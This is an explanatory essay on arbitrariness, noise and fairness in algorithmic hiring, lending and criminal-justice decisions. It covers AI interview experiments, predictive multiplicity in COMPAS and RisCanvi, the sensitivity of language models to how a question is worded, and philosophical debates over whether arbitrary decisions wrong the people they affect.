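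The increase in offers probably doesn't reflect lower standards, because the people hired did not turn out worse. Recruiters did score the AI's interviews higher than their own, mainly by giving medium scores where they might have given low ones. But among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to start the job and 6% more likely to still have it after a month. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms* adds that hired workers were no less productive. Better interviews most likely prevented some false rejections, meaning rejections of people who meet the standard. This is evidence of accuracy, though a month is a short time to judge an employee.

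The revision also describes the AI's interviews as more structured and consistent than the human ones. Jabarian and Henkel think this explains part of the gain, because when many recruiters each run interviews in their own way, their differences add noise to the information the company uses. On one measure, the AI did only slightly better. The 2025 version counted an interview as comprehensive if it covered enough of the required topics and opened and closed naturally enough. 42% of the AI's interviews met this standard, compared with 39% of the human ones.

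In the AI group, 3.30% of surveyed applicants reported discrimination because of their gender, compared with 5.98% in the human group. These reports record what applicants experienced, and cannot establish whether equally good men and women had equal chances. The AI interviews also introduced arbitrary factors that had little to do with who would be good at customer service. In 5% of them, the applicant ended the conversation because they did not want to talk to an AI, and in 7% the system had technical problems.

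*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, points out that the experiment covers only one company and one kind of job. After the experiment ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid position at the company as its chief AI economist. Other employers go further and let AI judge the answers too, but Jabarian and Henkel did not test how well that works. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice as widespread.

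### Language models beside judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. The decisions of law students in the same experiment resembled GPT-4o's.

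Eric Posner described another test in a lecture in April 2026. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, it involved a complicated dispute in which the court first had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied. Judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made errors of fact or law, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without a mistake. Because the rules had a right answer, this is evidence of accuracy as well as consistency. The war crimes experiment can't show accuracy in the same way, because people disagree about whether a judge should ever let sympathy count.

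Posner himself doubts that the models would make better judges. He noted that law students also apply rules rigidly, and that few people want them as judges. He argued that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. For a case that could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, ran a much larger comparison, with about 50,000 decisions by three language models, laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models were far less noisy than the humans, but only the humans balanced the law against what seemed just in the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice. Asking them to consider sympathy for the people involved made them only somewhat less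 rigid. A court that used such a model would get consistent decisions, but whoever wrote its instructions would decide in advance whether law or justice should prevail, a question judges now weigh in each case.

The models' consistency also depends on asking the question in the same way. One federal appeals judge consulted an AI model on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested language models on this kind of question and found that changing its format could sharply change the answer. The models' judgments were also a poor match for ordinary people's. If two judges asked the same model about the same policy in different words, they could get different answers, so the outcome could still depend on which judge heard the case.

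Sometimes even identical applications get different results. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) compares ordinary résumé screening by a language model with a method in which one AI agent represents the applicant and another the employer. The two methods passed similar numbers of applications, but not the same ones. When the researchers ran the screening again, some applications that had passed under only one method did not pass again. An employer who checked only the pass rate would have missed these differences.

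### Is an algorithm's discrimination easier to find?

Perhaps an algorithm that discriminates is preferable to a person who does, because its discrimination is easier to detect. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* that algorithms can offer a kind of transparency that investigators cannot get from human decision-makers.

An investigator can ask a recruiter why they rejected a woman, but the recruiter may lie or may not know. The investigator also can't have the recruiter judge the same application afresh with a man's name on it. The remark about squash became known because a researcher was there to hear it. To detect discrimination by people, researchers often have to send employers large numbers of invented applications and compare the replies. That can reveal a pattern, but it seldom proves what happened to one applicant.

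An investigator can change an applicant's name, leave everything else the same and run the algorithm again, thousands of times if necessary. An investigator can also examine the developers' choices of which outcome to predict, which facts to use and which past cases to train on. Amazon drew wide criticism for a résumé screener that penalized the word "women", as in the captain of a women's crew team. An engineer with access to such a program can measure the penalty, which nobody can do with a recruiter's prejudice.

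A fault in an algorithm may also be easier to correct than human bias. Li and colleagues note that evidence for the benefits of anti-bias training is weaker in real organizations than in laboratories. But in their simulation, changing one formula raised the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees from 4.2% to 24.3%.

Kleinberg and his co-authors say these benefits are not automatic, and in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020) they add that algorithms, as people use them today, can increase the risk of discrimination. They want legal and regulatory changes that would let investigators examine the process. Without access to the program, its training data and a record of the developers' choices, a rejected applicant may know even less about the decision than if a human recruiter had made it, since she could at least question the recruiter. Employers who use a language model may be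 in a similar position, because another company holds the training data.

Access to summary statistics is not enough either. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes a 2026 audit by Galdón-Clavell of a partly automated public employment service. The audit covered about 497,000 records matching candidates to vacancies. The overall figures suggested that groups fared equally, and disparities appeared only when the audit broke the records down by salary, age and combinations of characteristics.

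## How can one rule applied to everyone be arbitrary?

An algorithm that screens job applicants can apply one rule to everyone, yet there may be no good reason why a particular applicant fails. Its developers chose one model, but the same training data would often have supported others that are about equally accurate and reject different people. A model can also pick up patterns that have nothing to do with the job.

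### Snow and the word PORTABLE

A learning procedure keeps whatever patterns predict the known results, including accidents of the training data. Developers call this overfitting when the model then fails on new cases. A classic example is a program that seemed to tell wolves from dogs but relied heavily on whether there was snow in the photograph. Wolves often appear in winter landscapes, so this worked well on the training photographs, but it would not work for a wolf at a veterinary clinic.

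Another program seemed to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans. It had learned to look for the word PORTABLE, which portable scanners stamped on their images. Patients scanned on a portable machine were far more likely to have pneumonia, so the word was a useful clue at the hospital that supplied the training data. The program did not have the same success at other hospitals.

Developers usually hold back some cases from training and test the model on them. This catches coincidences in a small sample, but it wouldn't catch the model's reliance on snow, because the held-back photographs come from the same collection and have snow in them too.

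The same thing can happen to the programmer who has never used Docker. Suppose only four people in a firm's records lacked Docker experience, and all four happened to quit within a year. A screening algorithm might then deduct points from every later applicant without Docker experience. Like the coach's rule about sneakers, this rule would be consistent but lack a good reason.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

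Better data can reduce overfitting, but a second problem, predictive multiplicity, can remain. This occurs when several models are about equally accurate but give different predictions for the same person. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) illustrate it with 100 data points and four simple formulas, an example that is easy to adapt to hiring.

Suppose an employer wants to use the records of 100 past employees to predict who will stay for two years. Those with neither a degree nor experience struggled and left, those with both soon found better-paid work, and those with only one of the two stayed. No formula that adds up points for a degree and for experience can reproduce this pattern. Such a formula can get at most three of the four groups right, and any of the four can be the one it gets wrong.

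| 25 people in each group | Stayed? | Formula A | Formula B | Formula C | Formula D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Experience only | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Degree only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Each formula is right about 75 people, so accuracy gives the employer no reason to prefer one. To measure how much depends on the choice, Marx and his co-authors start from the model that the developers would normally use and consider every model whose error rate is at most slightly higher. They then define two quantities:

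ambiguity = the share of people whose prediction changes under at least one of these models

discrepancy = the largest share of people whose predictions change by switching to any single one of these models

If the employer starts with formula A, switching to any of the others changes 50 predictions, so the discrepancy is 50%. But each of the 100 people gets a different prediction under at least one of the other formulas, so the ambiguity is 100%.

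When two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. The discrepancy between them therefore can't exceed the sum of their error rates, which here is 50% (25% each). This limits multiplicity among very accurate models, but models that predict human behaviour are seldom very accurate.

Marx and colleagues measured both quantities in predictions of new arrests, using records of defendants scored by COMPAS. Their best formula was wrong about a third of the time. Among formulas at most one percentage point worse, the discrepancy was 17% and the ambiguity 44%. Across eight datasets on reoffending and missed court dates, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In predictions of violent crime, it also differed by race, at 72.9% for African American defendants and 37.2% for white defendants.

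Ambiguity is a worst-case measure. For each person, the researchers searched for an accurate model that would reverse that person's prediction, which no developer does. When they instead trained 1,100 models by varying some ordinary settings, ambiguity was only 10% and discrepancy was 7%.

### Counting the votes

A different approach is to ask how often two models from the same training procedure agree about a person. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, draw many random samples from the same records, train one model on each, and compare the predictions. If B models vote on a person, B₀ of them saying no and B₁ saying yes, the person's self-consistency is:

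self-consistency = 1 − 2·B₀·B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Self-consistency is the share of pairs of models that agree. Ten models form 45 pairs. If they split 6 to 4, then 6 × 4 = 24 pairs disagree and 21 agree, so self-consistency is 21/45, or about 0.47. If all ten agree, it is 1. With many models, an even split gives about 0.5.

In one demonstration with COMPAS data, 100 models all predicted that one defendant would reoffend, but split about evenly on another. The second defendant was not unusual. With 101 models of a more complex type, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, so at least 18 or so of the models differed from the majority. For nearly a quarter of the defendants, self-consistency was close to 0.5, so the predictions about them depended almost entirely on which records happened to be in the training sample.

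High self-consistency doesn't make a prediction right, because all 101 models can make the same mistake. The measure detects arbitrariness caused by chance differences between training samples, but it would miss a flaw that all the models share, such as relying on snow in the image.

### 78 ways to score a prisoner

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) applies these ideas to RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. RisCanvi uses 43 facts about a prisoner, such as education, drug use and age at the first offence, to rate their risk as low, medium or high. Prison staff use the rating in assessments that courts consider when deciding on parole.

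The outcome to predict was whether someone would return to prison within five years for a new crime. Returning to prison doesn't by itself count as reoffending, because people sometimes go back for a crime they committed before their first sentence. Singh and Castillo translated the legal rules into a labelling program, and specialists at the Catalan justice department corrected its mistakes until its labels matched theirs. The dataset covers 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's own training data. The reoffending rate was 39%.

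They tested their models on the 1,881 people released in 2019 and trained them on earlier releases. For releases from 2015 to 2018, the training data included only people who had already reoffended, because in 2019 nobody could yet know who would stay out of prison for five years.

Every model was a scoring sheet with non-negative whole-number weights, so progress in rehabilitation could never raise a prisoner's score. A computer first looked for an accurate sheet from ten random starting points. It then searched the sheets that were at most one percentage point less accurate for those whose error rates differed least by age, sex and nationality. This produced 78 models.

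The weights differed widely from sheet to sheet, but the predictions were mostly the same. Two models picked at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. If each model were wrong about a third of people and the mistakes were unrelated, two models would agree only 56% of the time (both right for 4/9 of people and both wrong for 1/9). But the models in Catalonia mostly made the same mistakes, and disagreed mainly about people with scores close to the threshold.

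Singh and Castillo conclude that having many equally good models doesn't necessarily lead to severe multiplicity. The 91% figure supports this, but the nearly 70% figure supports it less clearly. If all 78 models agree about nearly 70% of people, then slightly more than 30% receive a different prediction from at least one model. This share, the pool's ambiguity, is not far below the 44% for COMPAS, even though Marx and colleagues considered every formula within one percentage point and this pool contains only 78 models, all chosen to meet the same conditions on fairness and rehabilitation. A larger search might find more people whose prediction could change. Changing the model was unlikely to change the typical prisoner's rating, but nearly a third would have been rated differently by at least one equally defensible scoring sheet.

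### Asking a language model twice

Employers who screen with a language model usually don't train it, but they do choose how to ask the question. The answer can vary even if they change nothing. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters each choice. At a temperature of 0, the model should always pick the most likely piece. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested leading models of the time at this setting, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on 500 hard questions from real court cases. When the same question was repeated word for word, the models sometimes named a different winner.

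Rewording a question can also change a model's judgment. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes like the one about the trampoline. They asked each question in nine forms, for example by writing "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", by swapping options A and B, or by asking whether the model disagreed that the policy covered the claim. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same judgment in all nine forms.

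That result overstates the problem. Some of the forms had double negatives that would confuse people too, and most of the models were small. GPT-4, the most capable, gave the same judgment in at least seven of the nine forms for 125 of the 138 disputes. But a lawyer who chooses the wording can try several versions until the model gives the answer the client wants, a practice Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping".

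More natural changes of wording can matter much less. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint 4.7% of the time, after the researchers excluded rewrites that seemed to change the facts. It also decided 2.8% of cases differently when it received identical text again, so much of the 4.7% may not be due to wording.

The order of résumés affects longer lists as well as pairs. When Roy and colleagues showed their models four résumés at once, the strongest was most likely to win if it came last and less likely the closer it was to the top. File formats can matter too. Chen and Xiao imitated the errors that occur when software extracts text from a document, such as lines in the wrong order. For one small model, these errors reversed 47% of comparisons between candidates. A reversal can correct a mistake as well as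 cause one, but no applicant's chances should depend on how well a computer reads their file.

Some of this variation looks like discrimination but has no consistent direction. *HALF* (2025) reports that Claude 4 changed 9.1% of its decisions on résumés when only demographic details changed, while a very small open model changed 37%. Roy and colleagues compared scores for Indian surnames associated with legally protected castes and tribes against scores for other surnames, and found no significant overall difference. Yet one model gave the same IT résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar, whose surname is from the protected groups, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. For a legal job, another model scored the protected surname 23 points higher. An audit of group averages would find no bias in such scores, because the differences are noise, but a 23-point gap is easily enough to lose someone an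 interview.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy for noise is to average it out. An ensemble is a model that combines the outputs of several models, for example by averaging or a majority vote, so its answer depends less on any one training sample. Cooper and colleagues found that ensembles also tend to be more accurate than single models. But if 51 models vote yes and 50 vote no, one more sample could still change the result. Ensembles are also harder to explain, because a prisoner who can check the arithmetic on one scoring sheet would struggle to check 78.

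Another remedy is to let the computer abstain when the models disagree too much. Cooper and colleagues tried this with a minimum self-consistency of 0.75, which meant that at most 14 of 101 models could differ from the majority. On census data about people's incomes, single models had an error rate of 17%. With abstention, the error rate was 8% for people who still received a prediction, and it would have been close to 40% for the rest.

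Abstaining can leave many cases undecided. On the COMPAS data, almost half of the defendants would get no prediction at this threshold. A stricter rule would abstain whenever any of the equally good models disagrees. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) notes that the share of cases without a prediction would then equal the ambiguity, which was 44% for the COMPAS formulas. Somebody still has to decide these cases. If that is a judge or a recruiter, the outcome again depends on who happens to decide, and this affects exactly the people whose predictions were least certain. Abstention can also affect groups unequally. In the income data it was more common for men, though Cooper and colleagues rarely saw such differences elsewhere. When they averaged the models in groups before checking for disagreement, the computer abstained less often and more equally, but its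 error rate rose from 8% to 14%.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models assigns. They argue that doubt should count in the prisoner's favour when the consequences are punitive, and that prisoners lack the information to contest a score themselves. On the 2019 releases, their ordinary scoring sheets wrongly flagged 43% of the people who did not reoffend and missed 17% of those who did. Taking the lowest score changed these figures to 28% and 31%. Fewer people would stay in prison because of a false alarm, but the system would miss nearly twice as many reoffenders. (RisCanvi itself missed 84%.)

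This policy did better in 2019 than an ensemble or a random choice among the models, on a measure that gives equal weight to reoffenders and everyone else. It may not do so elsewhere. The training data left out recently released people who had stayed out of trouble, so the models probably overestimated risk, and taking the lowest score partly corrected this. On the training data, the policy was 72% accurate, compared with 76% for an ordinary sheet. An employer with ten jobs also could not give every borderline applicant the benefit of the doubt.

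Having many equally good models to choose from is also an opportunity, because some treat groups more equally than others. American discrimination law can require an employer or lender to adopt an alternative that serves its purpose equally well and harms a protected group less. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to look for one in mortgage lending. Developers can adjust the settings of one type of model, or they can compare different types from the start. The paper recommends comparing types for organizations with few resources, because the possible adjustments are practically endless.

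Searching among models takes staff time and computing, and someone must first decide which difference between groups to reduce. Making approval rates more equal, for example, can mean treating two similar borrowers differently. The search may also leave more than one model to choose from. When Marx and colleagues looked among their COMPAS formulas for those with the most equal accuracy across ethnic groups, 102 were still practically tied.

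A more serious problem is that a model may look fair by chance. Cooper and colleagues found that individual models trained on the same data had very different error rates for each group, and that most of the unfairness in common research datasets disappeared when they averaged over many models. A developer who tries a hundred models and keeps the one with the smallest gap between groups may therefore be choosing a model whose small gap is due to chance. The Catalan results support this worry, because the gap in false alarms under the ordinary scoring sheets fell from 30 percentage points on the training data to 2.5 points on the 2019 releases, without any search for fairer models. Developers need to confirm a model's fairness on new cases before they rely on it.

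### Isn't a fixed model at least consistent?

A defender of algorithms could accept all of this and reply that the luck ends once a firm has chosen its model, because every applicant then faces the same rule, whereas with the two managers, luck affects the decision on every file.

This is an advantage, but keeping the same model does not make its predictions more accurate. The two judges who sentenced the same two defendants had a mean squared error of 3. If Judge A alone had sentenced both, it would have been 1, and if Judge B alone had done so, it would have been 5. Choosing one of them at random to hear every case therefore gives an expected error of 3, the same as before. The rule that gave everyone 6 years did better because it used the average of the judges' sentences. Training one model and keeping it is closer to choosing a judge at random than to averaging. The programmer's result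 now depends on chance when the firm trained its model rather than on the day she applies, so applying again won't help her.

Models also seldom stay fixed for long, especially when an employer rents one from another company. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes two ways in which the model behind a familiar name can drift. The provider can keep the model but change its safety filters or default settings, or it can replace the model altogether. In both cases the employer sends its questions to the same name as before, and nothing in the answers shows that anything has changed. (The effect isn't always large: it cites one study in which two versions of GPT-3.5 showed largely the same biases in management decisions.)

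A new version of a model can be unpredictably stricter or more lenient than the last. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, compared five pairs of successive models and found that severity changed every time, in no consistent direction. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and the earlier Opus 4.6 scored the same critiques of research papers. The newer model's acceptance rate was 17 percentage points higher when the models saw only the critique, but 14 points lower when they also saw the paper. Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026, so an employer who always used the latest one could have judged spring and autumn applicants by noticeably different standards. Employers can prevent some of this by recording which version they use and rechecking their threshold before they switch.

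Organizations that build their own models have to update them too. European law requires regular evaluation of high-risk systems such as RisCanvi, and Singh and Castillo note that this may mean retraining them on newer data. A prisoner might finish school between two assessments to lower their risk score, then find that the retrained model gives education less weight.

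## Does an arbitrary decision wrong the person it misjudges?

Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an employer or lender who makes an isolated arbitrary decision normally wrongs nobody, even if the decision is bad for the person who receives it. Suppose a firm's screening algorithm rejects the programmer because four earlier employees without Docker experience happened to quit. She could do the job, and there is no good reason for the rule that excluded her. Most people would say that the firm has treated her unfairly, but Creel and Hellman would normally disagree if the decision were isolated.

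Their argument depends on the difference between harming people and wronging them. *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) follows the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg in describing a harm as a setback to someone's interests and a wrong as unjust treatment. If a company has good grounds for a layoff and its software justifiably selects a certain employee, the layoff may harm him badly without wronging him. The programmer was clearly harmed, but to show that the firm also wronged her, someone has to identify a duty it owed her and broke.

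### Which duty could the firm have broken?

An arbitrary decision might wrong someone by violating a duty to be predictable. People plan their lives around what employers and lenders are likely to do, so they have an interest in predictable decisions, but that interest alone doesn't give them a right to such decisions. Creel and Hellman think the best case for a right is an advertisement that lists the qualifications, because applicants may rely on the list when they decide where to spend their time, but they doubt even this case. They imagine an employer who interviews three people with all the advertised qualifications, realizes that she has misunderstood what the job needs, and hires someone with different ones. She doesn't seem to have wronged the three. If she has, it is because she invited them to rely on the advertisement, so an employer who announced nothing would have no such duty.

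An employer might instead owe applicants a rule that they can understand. Suppose he announces that he will hire whomever he wants, and his choices follow a pattern that neither he nor the applicants can put into words. Creel and Hellman doubt that this wrongs the people he turns down. American law does require lenders to explain why they refused a loan, but Creel and Hellman think other purposes can justify that requirement. An explanation makes it harder to hide a racist reason, shows borrowers what they could improve, and lets a borrower discover that her file wrongly records a bankruptcy. They argue that none of these purposes requires the lender's real rule to be comprehensible. But the second seems to require at least a rough understanding of the rule, because without one nobody can truthfully tell a borrower what to improve.

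A lender that tosses a coin for each loan seems to break a more basic duty to have some reason for refusing people something important. This complaint is common, and *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) cites evidence that people strongly dislike deliberate randomness in automated decisions. Creel and Hellman reply that the lender may have a reason for using the coin, such as a belief that lotteries are the fairest way to share out loans. The applicant must then argue that this was the wrong kind of reason. If she thinks the lender should have served the public or her, she needs to show that private lenders have such a duty. Even then, a lender that broke it would be at fault for neglecting the public or the borrower, whether or not its decision was arbitrary.

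### One mistake or a bad method

The remaining candidate is a duty to choose a method that serves one's own aims. Suppose 1,000 people who would repay a loan apply to a lender, and its program rejects 80 of them, including a nurse. If no available alternative would serve the lender better, the mistake about her doesn't make its method arbitrary in Creel and Hellman's sense.

Suppose the lender could have used, for the same price, a program that falsely rejects only 40 of the 1,000 and approves no more bad loans. If the lender had good evidence of this, its method is arbitrary. But the nurse's complaint is now about how the program performs across all cases and no longer depends on what happened to her, because the better program might have rejected her too.

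This definition has an awkward consequence when several models are equally accurate. The employer with four formulas, each of which judged 75 of 100 past employees correctly, would reject an applicant with experience but no degree only under formula C. She can't tell the employer that another formula would serve it better overall, so on this definition the choice of C is not arbitrary, even though it decided her case. However, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a growing literature that treats such choices as a threat to the legitimacy of algorithmic decisions, which are hard to justify if an equally defensible model would have given a different answer.

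The nurse must also decide whether to judge the lender by the facts or by the evidence it had. A hospital that bought the pneumonia program because of its early results, without knowing that it looked for the word PORTABLE, would have had a bad tool but some evidence that it worked. Creel and Hellman think any plausible duty must concern the evidence, because a duty to use whatever in fact works best would sometimes require people to act against their evidence.

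*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A "normatively correct" decision fits how the person really is, for example by approving someone who will repay. An "epistemically correct" decision is right given the features the decision-maker considers. A lender can be epistemically correct in refusing a reliable borrower if her record resembles those of people who defaulted.

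An employer that never tests its screening program may have no evidence that the program fails, so a duty to judge by the evidence would do little for applicants unless it included a duty to check whether the program works.

With these refinements, the nurse's complaint is that the lender used a program despite good evidence that it would serve the lender badly. Creel and Hellman find this a very odd complaint. A lender should take borrowers' interests into account, and sometimes those interests may outweigh its own. But this does not mean that the lender owes it to borrowers to be good at making money.

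The nurse could put her complaint in a way that avoids this oddity. She could say that nobody should impose a serious cost on other people for nothing. A builder who blocks a road to lay a water pipe can point to the pipe, but a builder who blocks it for no purpose has no excuse. In the same way, a lender with an accurate program can point to the losses it avoided. Creel and Hellman accept something close to this when many lenders exclude the same person, because they think exclusion on that scale is a harm that needs a justification. (*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) disputes that part of their argument.)

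The disagreement is therefore about whether a single refusal needs any justification. Perhaps it doesn't if the lender merely declines to give the nurse something she had no claim to. This is plausible for a loan she can easily get from another lender, but much less so for the only suitable job in her town.

### Treating like cases alike

The programmer could also complain if the firm interviewed another applicant who was no better than she was, since that seems to break the principle that like cases should be treated alike. Creel and Hellman think this complaint restates one of the earlier ones.

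The principle might mean only that a firm should apply its rule consistently. A fixed algorithm normally does this, but the two managers who disagreed about Docker did not. Or it might mean that the rule itself should give the same result to people who are alike. The legal scholar Peter Westen objected in 1982 that people are alike only with respect to some purpose. Creel and Hellman illustrate this with a tall man, Joe, and a short woman, Jane, who are equally good at making widgets. They are alike for the purposes of a widget factory, but not for those of a men's basketball team.

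If the factory's algorithm selects Jane and passes over Joe, it has treated like cases differently. But this just means the algorithm is worse than it could be at finding good widget makers, so Joe's complaint is again that the factory served its own aims badly. Treating like cases alike also doesn't require accuracy. If an algorithm wrongly rejects one good widget maker, following the principle would mean rejecting everyone else who is equally good.

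The principle of treating like cases alike settles little without a purpose, as a well-known dispute shows. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black people high-risk far more often than white people. But Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, so by that measure the program treated the groups equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that both sides could appeal to the same principle. One side could argue that people who behave alike should get the same score, and the other that people with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend. If reoffending rates differ between the groups, only a perfectly accurate program can satisfy both demands. Sometimes fairness even seems to require treating unlike cases alike, as when airports screen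 everyone's bags although some passengers pose much less risk than others.

Legal scholars have argued about whether the principle is empty ever since Westen's article. His objection is weaker where the law has already fixed the purpose. Asylum law sets out who qualifies, so two Colombians with equally strong claims are alike in the way that matters, whichever judge in Miami hears them. But if one of them qualifies and the court refuses him, the refusal itself wrongs him. Refusing the other applicant as well would make the court more consistent without helping the first. Comparison with a luckier applicant is often the best evidence that something went wrong, but the unequal treatment isn't what made the refusal wrong.

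### Promises, reliance and race

Creel and Hellman allow several exceptions. An employer can wrong applicants by breaking a promise to use certain criteria. Someone who spent years on a degree because an employer demanded it may have a claim based on reliance. In criminal justice, the stakes are high enough to create a duty to be accurate. And an employer who rejects a qualified applicant because of her race wrongs her.

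Creel and Hellman argue that arbitrariness is not what makes any of these decisions wrong, since even a racist rule can serve an employer's aims. They do see an indirect use for requiring rational decisions, because in American constitutional law, courts can "smoke out" an illegitimate purpose by examining whether a policy makes sense. Creel and Hellman take no position on whether a similar test would be as useful for algorithms.

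The exception for race may extend beyond rules that use race. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, consider what happens when equally good models disagree more about one group than another, as the COMPAS formulas did about African American defendants. Job applicants in that group have more trouble predicting which applications are worth their time. If they follow advice on how to improve, a new version of the model is also more likely to make their efforts useless. Ganesh and colleagues argue that greater arbitrariness for a protected group can count as discrimination in employment under Canadian law. An applicant outside the group who suffers from the same instability would need other grounds for a complaint, and the researchers point to a lack of legal arguments against the harmful effects of arbitrariness.

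### Reasons as a form of respect

In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas and his co-authors argue that we would not tolerate a lender who chose borrowers by the colour of their sneakers, because this shows a lack of respect for people with a lot at stake. The chance to apply to another lender, they add, may do little to change this. They accept that companies are often legally free to make poorly reasoned decisions, and that in theory better-run competitors should drive such companies out of the market, but they don't think this settles the moral question.

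This is the most direct challenge to Creel and Hellman's view, because it gives the borrower a complaint that isn't about the lender's profits. A lender who tested several programs carefully and still chose a bad one has not obviously shown disrespect to anyone, whereas one who never checked has treated the applicants' interests as not worth the trouble. Respect therefore seems to support a duty to check, which the evidence standard lacked, but not a duty to get every decision right.

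Some employers may fail even this modest test. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) writes that as far as he knows, companies selling machine-learning tools for hiring have never allowed independent audits of whether their products predict job performance. When journalists tested one video-analysis tool, it gave much higher scores to the same video after they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. He suspects that many employers don't care whether the tools work. Ordinary interviews are not very effective either, so an employer can switch to a cheap tool that barely works and save money with little loss in the quality of its staff.

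If he is right, such a tool is not arbitrary in Creel and Hellman's sense, because it serves the employer's aims, but for the applicant it is close to a random number generator. Narayanan thinks it harms applicants even if it treats every race and sex equally, because having to perform for a robot and guess what will earn a good score is demeaning. Few applicants in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment refused to talk to the AI interviewer, which suggests that not all of them feel this way, though people who need a job may accept treatment they find demeaning.

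### What public bodies owe

A government's decisions must meet a higher standard. American courts can set aside a federal agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious", and Barocas and colleagues explain that government rules often need a rational basis. A rule that does nothing for the government's stated goals can violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. They trace this standard to the government's monopoly, since a person refused by the benefits office can't apply elsewhere, as a person refused by a lender can. This is consistent with Creel and Hellman, who build their argument around employers and lenders and allow that other rights can make arbitrariness matter. But monopoly is a matter of degree, and a private employer that dominates a town may have nearly as much power over its applicants as a public office.

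Some public duties do not depend on how other people fare. Feinberg distinguished comparative justice, which depends on how a person's treatment compares with other people's, from noncomparative justice, where what a person is due can be settled without looking at anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that American constitutional law mostly handles comparative complaints under equal protection and noncomparative ones under due process.

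Narayanan applies this distinction to COMPAS. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity, one could still object that the state should not jail people for crimes they might commit, or that defendants can't understand and challenge their scores. He says he is not taking a side on whether jailing people for predicted crimes is just, but wants that debate to get as much attention as racial disparities do.

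He also cites a study by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson that asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk assessment tool can identify people who pose such a risk. On their view, a court that jails everyone above the same risk threshold can be consistent and still wrong each of them. Their method counts a day in jail as equally bad for an innocent person and a guilty one, and survey answers about imagined crimes are uncertain evidence. But the study tries to measure what the state owes any defendant, a question that comparisons between groups leave open.

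### A right to an explanation

Procedural duties matter most when people can't find out what they did wrong. In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to identify weak teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why. In Houston, a similar complaint about secret evaluation scores led to a court case in 2017.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses the Washington case in *The Right to Explanation* to argue that people have a moral right to explanations. She starts from what she calls informed self-advocacy, which covers having a say in the rules, planning how to meet them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes. People need these abilities most in institutions that they can't realistically avoid and where others have power over them. She defends the right on the grounds that explanations protect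 these abilities better than other kinds of information do, and that the burden on institutions is tolerable.

Her example of why other information falls short is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for all of them. All the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Someone without a lawyer in the family would probably not have known what a red score implied or that there was anything to challenge.

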